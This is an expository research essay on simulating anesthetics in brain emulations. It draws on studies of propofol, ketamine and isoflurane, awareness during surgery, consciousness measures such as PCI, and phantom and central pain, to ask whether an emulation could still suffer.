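Here x is how far the activity is from normal, and λ is the rate of recovery. If 1/λ is 100 milliseconds, less than 1% of the disturbance remains after half a second. If λ halves, about 8% remains, and the next stimulus arrives before the brain has recovered from the last one. Eisen and colleagues suggest that regions recovering this slowly cannot coordinate fast enough to produce awareness.

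When the team strengthened only the inhibitory connections in simulated networks, the networks became less stable, as the brain does under a drug that strengthens inhibition. MIT News attributes this surprising effect to inhibitory neurons restraining other inhibitory neurons, so more inhibition can release some cells from control. The simulation is weak evidence about real brains, because its neurons were connected at random, and strengthening all the connections in such a network was already known to destabilize it.

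Earlier research on people had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014) used electrodes on the surface of the brain and concluded that activity is close to instability in awake people and becomes more stable under propofol. Eisen and colleagues attribute the difference to the older statistical method. On their own recordings, that method predicted the next millisecond of activity less accurately than assuming that nothing would change, while their new method was more accurate than that assumption. In simulated networks whose true stability they knew, the new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.993 with the true values, compared with 0.714 for the old method's. These tests are a good reason to prefer their result, though it comes from only two monkeys.

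A 2026 follow-up, *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, found that ketamine and dexmedetomidine slow recovery as well, and that the slowing closely follows moment-to-moment changes in consciousness. Earl Miller, one of the senior researchers, told Trafton that the measure looks the same whichever drug an animal has received. His team is building a device that would use it to adjust patients' doses automatically. Modelers could adjust an emulation's simulated dose in a similar way, and more accurately, because they can read every simulated neuron's activity.

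Relying on that measure alone would be risky. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* compared the two drugs in recordings from one macaque. Propofol made bursts of activity across the cortex about ten times rarer, while ketamine made them only slightly rarer, and activity under ketamine still resembled that of a waking brain in several ways. People on ketamine often have dreamlike experiences, so a brain that recovers slowly from disturbances can probably still be conscious.

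### Models of the anesthetized cortex

In 2005, Ingo Bojak and David Liley published a model that covers an entire human cortex with a grid and calculates the average activity of the neurons at each point. They found more than 70,000 sets of parameter values that gave realistic firing rates and EEGs, then simulated a dose of isoflurane with each set. In patients, the total power of the EEG often rises at first as the drug takes effect, and then falls. Only 86 of the sets, about one in 800, showed this strongly, even though every set had produced realistic activity without the drug.

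A model that tracks only average activity at each point on a grid can't show which neurons keep firing, and for pain that may be the most important thing to know. Modelers accept this limitation because simulating individual neurons is so demanding. *Emergence of spatially heterogeneous burst suppression in a neural field model* concerns a state of deep anesthesia in which bursts of activity alternate with near silence, in a pattern that varies from place to place. It estimates that simulating this state neuron by neuron would take about a billion neurons and a trillion synapses, and notes that even with enough computing power, nobody could specify the wiring realistically.

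In *Thalamocortical model for a propofol-induced α-rhythm associated with loss of consciousness*, Ching, Cimenser and colleagues (2010) modeled only the alpha rhythm at the front of the head. They simulated 122 cortical neurons and connected them to two types of cell in the thalamus. To imitate propofol, they increased the conductance and decay time of the GABA-A synapses, as in the example above. With no drug, the simulated EEG had a rhythm of about 40 Hz, and the thalamus was barely involved. The rhythm slowed as inhibition increased, and settled at 10 to 13 Hz when the inhibitory current reached three times its normal strength. At that level, two groups of cortical neurons that had been firing independently began to fire synchronously.

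The model also shows how more inhibition can make cells in the thalamus more active. Strong inhibition lowers the voltage of the cells that relay signals to the cortex. The low voltage slowly opens another set of channels, which prime the cells to fire a burst at the next signal from the cortex. The burst excites the inhibitory cells of the thalamus, which inhibit the relay cells again, and the cycle repeats about 11 times a second. When the researchers made the cortical input faster or slower, the thalamus kept responding at about 11 Hz. They suggest that a thalamus locked into this rhythm relays particular signals from the senses poorly.

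The earlier models left out the slow waves, which also appear when people lose consciousness, and treated each neuron as a single point without branches. Later models filled some of these gaps. *Rapid thalamocortical network switching mediated by cortical synchronization underlies propofol-induced EEG signatures* (Soplata, Adam and colleagues, 2023) added influences from the brainstem and reproduced how both the alpha rhythm and the slow waves change as the dose increases.

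Another gap concerns the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which is present when a person is awake with closed eyes and disappears under propofol. A 2026 review, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes a model in which this loss and the appearance of a different alpha rhythm at the front have separate causes. Stronger GABA inhibition produces the rhythm at the front, while the one at the back disappears because less current flows through HCN channels, which help thalamic cells to fire. If that is right, a modeler who edited only the GABA-A receptors would get the new rhythm but wrongly keep the old one. Most models have used this kind of edit. *A Pharmacokinetics-Neural Mass Model (PK-NMM) for the Simulation of EEG Activity* notes that they usually represent propofol as a single number that scales inhibition.

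### From receptors to the whole brain

Sacha and colleagues connected the scales more systematically, starting with a network of 10,000 spiking neurons, four-fifths of them excitatory. Lengthening the decay of inhibition from 5 to 7 milliseconds changed the network's steady, irregular firing into alternating bursts and silences. The model's excitatory neurons become harder to excite as they fire. The network normally keeps firing despite this, but with longer inhibition it falls silent until the neurons recover. Shortening the excitatory inputs from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds, to imitate ketamine, had the same effect.

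For any given amount of tiring, steady activity becomes impossible once the decay time passes a critical value. *Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness* mentions that monkeys given propofol lose and regain consciousness abruptly, and this threshold could help explain why. Modelers who raised a simulated dose in large steps might also jump from no visible effect to a very deep one.

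The team then derived equations for the network's average behavior, used them for each of 68 regions of the human cortex and connected the regions according to brain scans. They compared this model with scans of 26 people who were awake and then under propofol. Under the drug, regions that were active together were more often ones with strong physical connections. The model reproduced this change but overestimated its size. It also correctly showed no such change for ketamine. When the researchers briefly stimulated one region of the model, the activity spread widely in the waking state but stayed local and died out quickly under either simulated drug.

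These are the most impressive results so far for simulating an anesthetic, but they have several weaknesses. In the whole-brain runs, the team changed the decay times and also made the excitatory neurons fatigue six times as strongly, so the results cannot be attributed to the receptor changes alone. The human data on the spread of a stimulus came from propofol, xenon and a sedative called midazolam, so they do not test the model's prediction for ketamine. The model has only two types of neuron, with the same properties in every region. It also leaves out the thalamus and spinal cord, so it could not show whether a nociceptive signal still gets through.

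In 2026, researchers also tried to simulate more neurons individually. *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA* runs large networks of spiking neurons on reconfigurable chips to study how changes at synapses spread through the cortex. Such hardware makes large simulations easier to run, but researchers still lack the necessary wiring and receptor data. Eisen's team has not yet built a realistic model of how ketamine and dexmedetomidine slow the brain's recovery, which Eisen describes as a future project.

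### Worms under isoflurane

The roundworm *C. elegans* could provide a much stricter test, because researchers can record from many of its neurons at once and know which is which. Chang and colleagues imaged the heads of 15 worms at 0%, 2% and 4% isoflurane, for ten minutes at each concentration. At 3%, half of worms no longer react to a sharp touch. The team used colored markers to identify about 45 neurons per recording and measured each neuron's activity by how much its fluorescence varied.

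| Transmitter the neuron releases | Change in activity at 2% | Change at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | −28% | −55% |
| Glutamate | −20% | −31% |
| GABA | −22%, possibly by chance | −40% |
| Dopamine | No clear change | No clear change |

Isoflurane suppressed most types of neurons rather than acting mainly on one. The neurons that had been most active in the awake worm lost the most activity. These included AVA and AVE, highly connected neurons that help control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. At 2% isoflurane, their activity fell by 36% and 43%. The pattern is probably somewhat exaggerated because the awake recording always came first. A neuron that happened to be unusually active in that recording would tend to be less active in the next one even without a drug.

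Isoflurane also weakened the coordination between neurons. The average correlation between the signals of two neurons connected by a synapse fell from 0.214 to 0.135 at 4% isoflurane. But the correlation roughly doubled, from 0.128 to 0.262, in pairs where the first neuron releases GABA. Inhibition normally makes the second neuron quiet when the first is active, so the rise suggests that these synapses had stopped working properly.

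To use these results as a test, modelers would tune an emulated worm to recordings of awake worms, add simulated isoflurane and see whether both patterns appeared. Testing only for reduced activity would be too easy, because a program could produce a 40% drop by multiplying every neuron's signal by 0.6. That would leave the correlations unchanged, since a correlation does not depend on the size of the signals. A model that also matched the correlations, including the rise at GABA synapses, would have to get something right about how the drug alters communication between neurons.

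The worm also suits this test because researchers have mapped which genes its neurons use. Modelers would therefore know where to put many of isoflurane's targets, which they wouldn't know for a mouse. They would still have to decide how strongly the drug affects each target. They would also have to simulate the second drug that Chang's team used to paralyze the worms, because it may affect some neurons as well as the muscles.

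Nobody can run this test today, because no emulation reproduces a worm's normal brain activity. Checking whether the emulated worm stops moving would not be a good substitute. *Anesthesia isn't sleep* (Chang, Mazuera and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reported that worms also stop moving in their sleep-like state, but that their neurons show a different pattern of activity than under anesthesia. An emulated worm that stopped moving might therefore only be asleep, and might wake up when something hurt it.

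### Why a matching EEG is not enough

Most models of anesthesia have to match an EEG or a brain scan, because those are the data available for people. An EEG adds up the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so different patterns of activity can produce the same EEG. For example, the total is 10 whether one group of neurons contributes 9 units and another contributes 1, or each contributes 5. If the second group makes pain unpleasant, pain might feel very different in those two cases even though the EEG is the same.

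Quite different changes to a model can produce the same EEG pattern. Ching's team explained features of the propofol EEG by stronger inhibition in loops between the cortex and thalamus. *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* closely reproduces the propofol EEG's spectrum with a model that relies on a change in signal travel time between the two. At most one of these can be the full explanation, and we can't tell which from the EEG alone.

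An error in an emulation could look like anesthesia. *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness* describes a model that reproduced brain scans of people under propofol when researchers increased inhibition in regions with the receptors that propofol acts on. Randomizing the model's wiring, without simulating the drug, also produced activity typical of unconsciousness. If software traced many of an emulated mouse's connections wrongly, the emulation's activity might resemble that of an anesthetized mouse. Researchers might then conclude that it could not suffer, when they did not know what state it was in.

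The EEG can also stay the same while the dose changes. The 2026 review describes a study of 16 people whose slow waves grew after they stopped responding and then leveled off, even as the propofol concentration kept rising. A model that matched the slow waves at one dose might therefore be imitating a much lighter or deeper state. The timing of the alpha rhythm relative to the slow waves is more informative, and a model could get it wrong even if both rhythms had the right strength. According to *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, the alpha rhythm is strongest at the low point of each slow wave around the time people lose consciousness, and at the high point under deeper anesthesia.

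The usual EEG signs of anesthesia may not apply to animals without a cortex. *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing* found no slow waves in anesthetized flies, although the central part of their brains responded less to what they saw. An emulated fly that produced slow waves under isoflurane would therefore be less accurate than one that didn't.

Even a perfect match with the scalp EEG would cover only part of what an anesthetic does, because the EEG mainly reflects the cortex and propofol strengthens inhibition throughout the central nervous system. To find out whether a simulated anesthetic also works in the spinal cord and brainstem, modelers would have to apply a nociceptive stimulus, record the responses there at several doses, and compare them with recordings from animals given the real drug.

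## Would an anesthetized emulation be unconscious?

An emulation under a simulated anesthetic might still have experiences, even if it did not react to injury and remembered nothing afterward. Some patients under general anesthesia can squeeze a doctor's hand to report pain they later don't remember, and others dream. A large enough dose probably prevents pain, but no existing measure could confirm that an emulation felt nothing.

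### Experience, connection, response and memory

An anesthetic can remove experience, connection, responsiveness and memory, though not always together. Experience includes anything a person feels or perceives, even in a dream. Connection means that some of the experience comes from the person's surroundings or body, such as a surgeon's voice or the pain of a cut. Responsiveness is the ability to react, and memory is the ability to recall the experience later. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* points out that anesthesiologists have long treated responsiveness as a sign of consciousness, although either can occur without the other.

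| Situation | Experience | Connection | Response | Later memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep anesthesia, as intended | No | No | No | No |
| Dreaming under an anesthetic | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Squeezing a hand when asked | Probably | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Awake but paralyzed | Yes | Yes | No | Often |

An anesthetic spares a patient the pain of surgery only if it stops all experience or disconnects the patient's experience from what is happening to their body. A patient who only loses the ability to respond or form memories can still feel pain, even if other people don't notice it or the patient doesn't remember it afterward.

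Memory and wakefulness depend on partly different receptors. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lacked GABA-A receptors containing the α5 subunit. The anesthetic etomidate sedated these mice as much as it sedated ordinary mice but did not impair their memory. A modeler who strengthened inhibition only at α5 receptors might therefore make an emulation forget an operation without making it unconscious.

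### Asking a patient to squeeze a hand

Many surgical patients receive an anesthetic and a paralyzing drug. The paralyzing drug keeps them still and makes it easier to put a breathing tube down the throat, but it also prevents patients who are awake from telling anyone. In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, Pandit (2025) explains how the isolated forearm technique, introduced in the 1970s, lets these patients signal that they are awake.

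Once the anesthetic has taken effect, the anesthesiologist inflates a cuff around one arm, tightly enough to stop blood from reaching the forearm, and then injects the paralyzing drug elsewhere, so that it paralyzes the rest of the body but can't reach the isolated hand. When little of the drug is left in the blood, the anesthesiologist can release the cuff and use a nerve stimulator to check that the hand still works. Somebody then addresses the patient by name and asks for a squeeze. Veeva's *Conscious2 study of the isolated forearm technique commands* gives the example "Mrs. Jones, if you can hear me, squeeze my hand". If the patient responds, the speaker may then ask for two squeezes if the patient is in pain.

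Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults at six hospitals just after intubation. Twelve (4.6%) responded with a squeeze, and five of those squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

The patients who responded were 39 years old on average and the others 51, so Richard Lennertz, Robert Sanders and colleagues then studied 338 patients aged 18 to 40. This time 37 patients (11%) responded. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), about half of them indicated that they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery. Women responded about twice as often as men. Patients who received anesthetic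 continuously until intubation, instead of a single dose beforehand, were less likely to respond.

Some of the squeezes may have been coincidences. Lennertz's team also spoke nonsense to the patients. Thirteen responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse, which suggests that at least some patients understood the command.

Other studies have found much higher rates. In an analysis of 22 forearm studies that the ketamine review cites, 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. But *Making brain monitoring routine* cautions that these studies often used deliberately low doses. The 4.6% figure is a better guide to ordinary practice, although it covers only the minutes after intubation, so it would miss anyone who became aware later.

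Monitors that convert the EEG into a single score would not have reliably identified these patients. In the study by Sanders and colleagues, scores before intubation averaged 54 for patients who responded and 42 for the others, but the two groups' scores overlapped widely. Pandit cites a more worrying experiment in which volunteers were paralyzed but fully awake. Their scores fell as low as 44, and under guidelines a score of 55 to 60 is already low enough for surgery.

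### Why so few patients remember

Remembered awareness is far rarer than responses to commands. The Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected reports from patients in the UK who said they had been aware during general anesthesia. Cook and Pandit's *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* estimates about one such report for every 19,000 anesthetics. Studies that interview patients after surgery, often several times over a month, find about one case in 600.

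| What researchers counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Patients aged 18 to 40 who responded to a command | 1 in 9 |
| Adults of all ages who responded to a command | 1 in 22 |
| Patients who remembered being aware when interviewed | 1 in 600 |
| Patients who reported a memory to the health service | 1 in 19,000 |

If the last three rates applied to the same million patients, about 46,000 would respond to a command, 1,700 would remember being aware if someone asked, and 50 would report it. The studies involved different patients and drugs, so this comparison is rough. The numbers differ so much because each method requires more of the patient than the one before. Squeezing a hand takes a few seconds of awareness. An interview reveals the episode only if the patient still remembers it, and the audit includes it only if the patient also told somebody. Cook and Pandit suggest that some patients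 don't report the experience because they find it too trivial, and others because they find it too traumatic.

An experience that people cannot recall may still leave traces. The University of Turku's *Consciousness Is Partly Preserved during General Anaesthesia* describes an experiment in which researchers played sentences and unpleasant sounds to volunteers under propofol or dexmedetomidine. After waking, the volunteers did not remember the sentences, but they reacted faster to the unpleasant sounds than to new ones. Their brains had therefore processed the sounds, although the volunteers may not have consciously heard them.

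If an emulated person woke from simulated surgery and said that it had not hurt, that would be weak evidence that they had felt no pain, because they might have felt it and forgotten.

### Cutting off movement

In the audit, patients who had received a paralyzing drug reported awareness about once in 8,200 anesthetics, compared with once in 135,900 for the rest. One likely reason is that patients who can move do so when the anesthetic is too weak, and the anesthesiologist then gives more. Pandit adds that patients found the paralysis more distressing than any pain, because they recognized pain but had never been unable to move before. Some felt entombed. Only patients who had been paralyzed developed psychological trauma.

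Disconnecting an emulated mouse's motor neurons from its virtual muscles would act like a paralyzing drug. The mouse would lie still while researchers broke its leg, but the edit would not relieve any of its pain.

A mouse emulation whose commands moved nothing might be more awake than one with a working virtual body, even on the same simulated dose. In the theory that Pandit favors, lower parts of the brain start a movement and send a copy of the command to the cortex, which compares it with the sensations that come back. If the body does not move, the mismatch rouses the cortex. The theory is speculative, but modelers could easily take the precaution of letting the virtual body move or supplying the sensations of movement.

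Pandit also uses the theory to question what the forearm studies show. Patients in these studies rarely move the free hand until someone asks them to, even during surgery. Lightly anesthetized patients who are not paralyzed often move in response to surgery, but in two studies of 300 such patients, none followed a command. Paralyzing most of the body may therefore cause some of the awareness that the technique detects. If so, the forearm studies overestimate how often an emulation that could move freely would be aware. They would still show that a person can be aware under an anesthetic, and the simplest explanation of a second squeeze is that the patient was in pain.

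### Dreaming under anesthetics

In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) reviewed 157 studies of people who, while under an anesthetic, had experiences that did not come from their surroundings. In large studies of patients, typically 3% to 8% remembered dreaming. In experiments with healthy volunteers, the figure was often 40% to 80%, partly because the experimenters asked as soon as the volunteers woke up.

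| Drug | Patients who recalled dreams | Volunteers who recalled dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0% to 95% | 44% to 100% |
| Propofol | 0% to 64% | 0% to 77% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3% to 41% | 36% to 93% |

The studies used different doses and questions, so the ranges are wide and we can infer little from them about any particular operation. Some experiments compared the drugs directly. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that 15 of 18 volunteers described experiences after dexmedetomidine, compared with 4 of 11 after propofol. The researchers could not interview the volunteers who had taken a form of ketamine, because the drug was still affecting them.

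Most of the dreams were pleasant and concerned family, work or holidays. Dreams under ketamine were stranger, with sensations of floating or of a distorted body, and nightmares seemed more likely. Patients who dreamed were no more likely than others to have been aware of their surgery.

A disconnected emulation would probably not feel the pain of an operation, even if it kept dreaming. Researchers could choose a drug that rarely causes nightmares in people, but an emulated mouse could not report its dreams.

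### Measuring consciousness without a response

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the best-known attempt to detect consciousness in people who cannot respond. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads over the next fraction of a second. Researchers repeat this up to a few hundred times to average out random activity. In the original version, software converts the averaged response into a grid of ones and zeros and compresses it like a zip file. The less the grid compresses, the higher the score.

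The table shows invented responses in four brain areas. Each group of four digits represents one area at four successive moments, and a 1 means the area responded.

| Response to the pulse | Grid | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in one area | 1111 0000 0000 0000 | "First area on, the rest off" |
| Spreads, but every area does the same thing | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | "All on" |
| Spreads, and the areas respond differently | 1100 0110 1011 0101 | Hardly shorter than the grid itself |

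Only the last response would score highly on the index, which is based on the idea that a conscious brain needs parts that communicate but do different things.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) calibrated the index on 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* then applied the cutoff to a new group of people with severe brain injuries. Eleven of 12 patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness scored above it, as did four of 11 who showed none. Nobody could ask those four whether they were conscious, so it is unclear whether they were conscious but unable to show it or the index was wrong.

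In the first results with anesthetics, the scores matched the volunteers' reports. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues found low scores under propofol and xenon, and the volunteers afterward reported no experiences. Under ketamine the scores were high, and the volunteers reported vivid dreams.

However, a more recent experiment suggests that people can have experiences while sedated with propofol. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) gave 20 volunteers enough propofol that only a hard pinch of the shoulder muscle and a loud call could rouse them. They woke the volunteers 52 times and immediately asked what they had been experiencing. Many answers were missing or unintelligible, but 24 of the 29 usable ones suggested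 an experience, including one volunteer's description of a dog and an exciting chase.

On the version of the index this team used, the volunteers averaged 54 when awake and 22 when sedated. During sedation, however, the score did not predict who had been dreaming. It averaged 22 before awakenings with an experience and 27 before those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a real relationship, because only five awakenings were without an experience and the recordings ended a minute before the volunteers woke. But if the volunteers' reports were accurate, people can have experiences while their scores are low.

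There is even less evidence for dexmedetomidine, which often causes dreams in experiments. The plan for a new trial, *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, notes that only one earlier study had combined magnetic pulses and EEG in people sedated with the drug.

Modelers could measure the index in an emulation without a magnet, by making chosen neurons fire and recording the response of every other neuron. Sacha and colleagues calculated the index in their model of the human cortex, and the score fell when they simulated either propofol-like drugs or drugs that block NMDA receptors. Xenon blocks these receptors and lowers people's scores, but ketamine also blocks them and leaves people's scores high. Someone who used this model to test simulated ketamine might wrongly conclude that the drug had ended all experience.

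The same simulation shows that a high score is not enough to establish consciousness in software. The model scores higher in its waking state, but it tracks only the average activity of whole brain regions, and few people would think it feels anything.

### Restoring a saved state

Researchers could save a copy of an emulated mouse, break its leg, run the simulation for an hour and then restore the saved copy. This would erase the hour more completely than any drug can, because a drugged brain may keep traces of what happened. But if the mouse can feel pain, it would still have been in pain for that hour. A thousand one-minute tests, with a restore after each one, would cause such a mouse almost 17 hours of pain that it would not remember.

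There are good reasons to think forgotten pain matters less than remembered pain. Much of the harm comes later, as fear, bad dreams or avoidance of doctors. Some people who reported awareness to the British audit had avoided reminders of it for decades. By contrast, Pandit says patients in forearm studies don't develop anxiety afterward. One could also argue that what matters is how a person's whole life goes for them, and that a painful hour has little effect on this if it changes none of their memories, plans or relationships.

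But forgetting pain afterward doesn't change what it was like. If forgetting made pain harmless, surgeons could replace anesthetics with a paralyzing drug and a drug that prevents memories from forming. Hardly anyone would agree to such an operation if a real anesthetic were available. People who die in pain don't remember it afterward either, and nobody thinks doctors should therefore withhold morphine from them.

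The later harms explain why remembered pain is worse, but they don't show that forgotten pain is harmless. A restored emulation is also worse off in one way than a patient who forgets an operation, because the patient keeps the operation's benefit, while restoring the emulation removes anything it might have gained. Restoration is still worth using alongside pain relief, since it prevents lasting fear and lasting changes in the emulation's nociceptive pathways. But it is a bad substitute for pain relief, especially because it makes painful experiments so easy to repeat.

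### What full access to the emulation would add

Modelers could learn much more about an anesthetized emulation than doctors can learn about a patient. They could follow a nociceptive signal from neuron to neuron and see where it stopped. With an emulated person, they could also improve on the experiment by Bajwa and colleagues by copying the emulation at any moment, instantly removing the simulated drug from the copy and asking what it had just been experiencing. The copy would have no leftover drug to confuse it, but it might have formed no memories to report.

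The mice without α5 receptors suggest a possible solution. Modelers could leave out the anesthetic's effect on those receptors, so that the emulation might remember what happened while it was sedated. This would not work with a mouse, and modelers could not be sure that the change left the emulation's experience unchanged. They would also have to stop any painful input before waking a copy, or the test could hurt someone.

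Complete recordings would still need interpreting. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* notes that similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness. Even for living human tissue, researchers can draw different conclusions from similar data. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting much of the cortex on one side from the rest of the brain, leaving it in place with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* describes two brain-scanning studies that found intact networks in the disconnected cortex. Researchers in one study interpreted their results as a sign of reduced consciousness, while those in the other considered that the tissue might be an "island of awareness". The tissue cannot move or report anything, much like an emulation with no outputs.

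Theories of consciousness also disagree about whether software, including an emulation, can be conscious at all. Integrated information theory, which partly inspired PCI, holds that consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system. Leading proponents of the theory think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while it simulated a brain perfectly. A functionalist could conclude that the same simulation, with the same PCI score, was as conscious as the original brain. Recording more neurons would not settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same recordings.

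Anesthesiologists have to limit the dose because too much can stop a patient's breathing or lower blood pressure dangerously. An emulated brain doesn't need breathing or blood flow unless the modelers simulate that need, so they could use a dose that would kill a living animal. Under most theories of consciousness, little or no experience would remain at doses high enough to silence nearly all of the cortex, but there would also be little brain activity left to study.

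## What suffering could remain once nociception is gone?

An emulation without nociception could still feel pain, because a brain can produce pain with no signal from the body. It could also feel breathless, sick, thirsty, frightened, lonely or depressed, none of which requires nociceptors. Modelers could prevent some of this distress by giving the emulation a well-made virtual body and a safe place to live. Removing every unpleasant feeling would be a much bigger change, and no known person or animal lacks them all.

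### Pain after amputation, spinal injury and stroke

Most people who lose a limb go on to feel pain in the missing limb. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain in people* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 datasets covering 12,738 people and estimated that 64% had phantom limb pain. The results ranged from below 30% to 86%, and none of the studies used a measure validated for phantom limb pain. A later South African survey by the same group, *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, found it in 72% of amputees. A German registry described in *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* found it in 58%.

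Damage to the spinal cord often causes pain too, sometimes in legs where the person feels nothing else. In *Acute injury characteristics predict chronic neuropathic pain development after spinal cord injury*, 36 of 61 patients (59%) had neuropathic pain six and twelve months after the injury.

Pain is less common after a stroke. Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome*, found it in 100 of 720 patients (14%) whose strokes were caused by a blocked artery. The rate can exceed 50% after strokes in the thalamus or the lowest part of the brainstem. *Stroke-Induced Central Pain* links the pain to damage in the spinothalamic pathways and reports that it usually begins one to three months after the stroke.

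That delay matters to anyone who silences the same pathways in an emulation that can adapt, because an hour of testing might show no problem. Even if the simulation ran ten times faster than real life, covering three months would take nine days.

The causes are uncertain and may differ between conditions. Cut nerves can fire without a stimulus, at the stump and in clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. In 2014 Vaso, Devor and colleagues put local anesthetic near those clusters in leg amputees and temporarily relieved their phantom pain. An emulation of the brain alone would not include the stump or the clusters, so it would have no pain from this source unless modelers simulated the stray signals.

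Other explanations place the source of the pain in the spinal cord or brain, which an emulation would include. AAPM&R's *spinal cord injury related pain*, a guide for rehabilitation doctors, says that neuropathic pain implies a source within the nervous system's sensory pathways. It cites evidence for central sensitization, in which neurons become overresponsive, and for cortical reorganization, in which areas of cortex that have lost their input begin to respond to other parts of the body. Herta Flor and colleagues reported in 1995 that arm amputees with more reorganization had more phantom pain. But in 2013 Tamar Makin and colleagues found that amputees with more pain had better preserved activity in the cortical area for the missing hand, which is hard to reconcile with reorganization causing the pain.

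### Melzack's neuromatrix

Ronald Melzack, who had helped devise the gate control theory, came to think that it could not explain why people with completely severed spinal cords still felt pain in their legs, since no signal from the legs could reach the brain. Around 1990 he proposed that the brain contains a "neuromatrix", a network linking the thalamus, the cortex and the limbic system. In his theory, genes lay down this network and experience modifies it. Its activity produces the feeling of having a body, including any pain in it. Signals from the body normally shape this activity but are not necessary for it.

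In Melzack's account, a network that has lost its normal input may produce an abnormal pattern, which the person feels as burning. The brain may also send stronger and stronger commands to a limb that does not move, which the person feels as cramp.

The theory fits pain after spinal injury well, but critics find it too vague to test. It does not identify the neurons in the network or explain why about a third of amputees have no phantom pain. Vaso's team also relieved phantom pain with a local anesthetic, which suggests that many phantom pains depend on signals from outside the brain.

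If genes build a network for the whole body, some people born without a limb should feel a phantom one. Melzack and colleagues reported in 1997 that about a fifth of them did. Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman, born without forearms or legs, who had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. When they stimulated her cortex with magnetic pulses, she felt sensations in her phantom hands.

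These reports are disputed. Many rely on adults' memories of childhood, and a person could learn to feel a phantom limb by using an artificial one or watching other people move. Limakatso and colleagues acknowledge reports of phantom pain in people born without a limb, but say it appears to be more common after amputation. Phantom limbs can also be painless. The reports are therefore better evidence that a brain can represent a body part it never had than that it will feel pain there.

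### A brain without a body

An emulated brain with no body would lose far more input than any amputee, because it would receive nothing from skin, muscles, gut, heart or lungs from the moment it started running. Silence is the safest input from nociceptors, but modelers may assume the same is true of other nerves and of hormones, where silence can be a sign of trouble.

| Signal missing from the emulation | What its absence normally indicates |
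|---|---|
| Nociceptors | No injury |
| Sensors of low oxygen in the neck | Plenty of oxygen |
| Touch and joint sensors | A numb or missing limb |
| Stretch sensors in the lungs | Lungs that are not filling |
| Stretch sensors in the stomach | An empty stomach |
| Leptin, a hormone from body fat | Starvation |

People who cannot make leptin are ravenously hungry, and a faithful emulation might be too if a modeler set every hormone to zero for simplicity. A crudely simulated body could be as bad as no body. If the simulated lungs filled only halfway with each breath, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating.

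The comparison with patients fails in several ways. An emulation has no damaged nerves firing at random and no bleeding, swelling or scarring. If its synapses have fixed strengths, its cortex cannot reorganize. Unlike doctors treating someone with a severed spinal cord, modelers can also replace the missing input, for example by replaying signals recorded from a healthy animal at rest, leaving out only those from nociceptors.

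A volunteer whose arm is numbed by a nerve block may be a closer comparison. Volunteers often feel a phantom arm within an hour, usually without pain. This suggests that an emulation cut off from its body might be confused about where its limbs were without being in pain, at least in a short run. But the volunteer can still feel the rest of their body and knows that feeling in the arm will return.

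### Air hunger, nausea and thirst

Air hunger is the feeling of not getting enough air. It grows as carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and eases as the lungs fill. In 1990 Robert Banzett and colleagues completely paralyzed volunteers, kept them breathing with a ventilator and raised their carbon dioxide. The volunteers still felt air hunger, so it does not depend on straining the breathing muscles. An emulated brain with no chest to move could presumably feel it too.

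Extra carbon dioxide can also cause fear. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) had 64 healthy people inhale air containing 0%, 9%, 17.5% or 35% carbon dioxide. The more carbon dioxide they inhaled, the worse they felt, and their descriptions matched the medical definition of panic.

Rats freeze or try to flee at similar concentrations of CO2. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* treats this as some evidence that they feel anxiety, fear or panic, though individual rats vary, as people do. Researchers could watch for the same behavior in an emulated rat.

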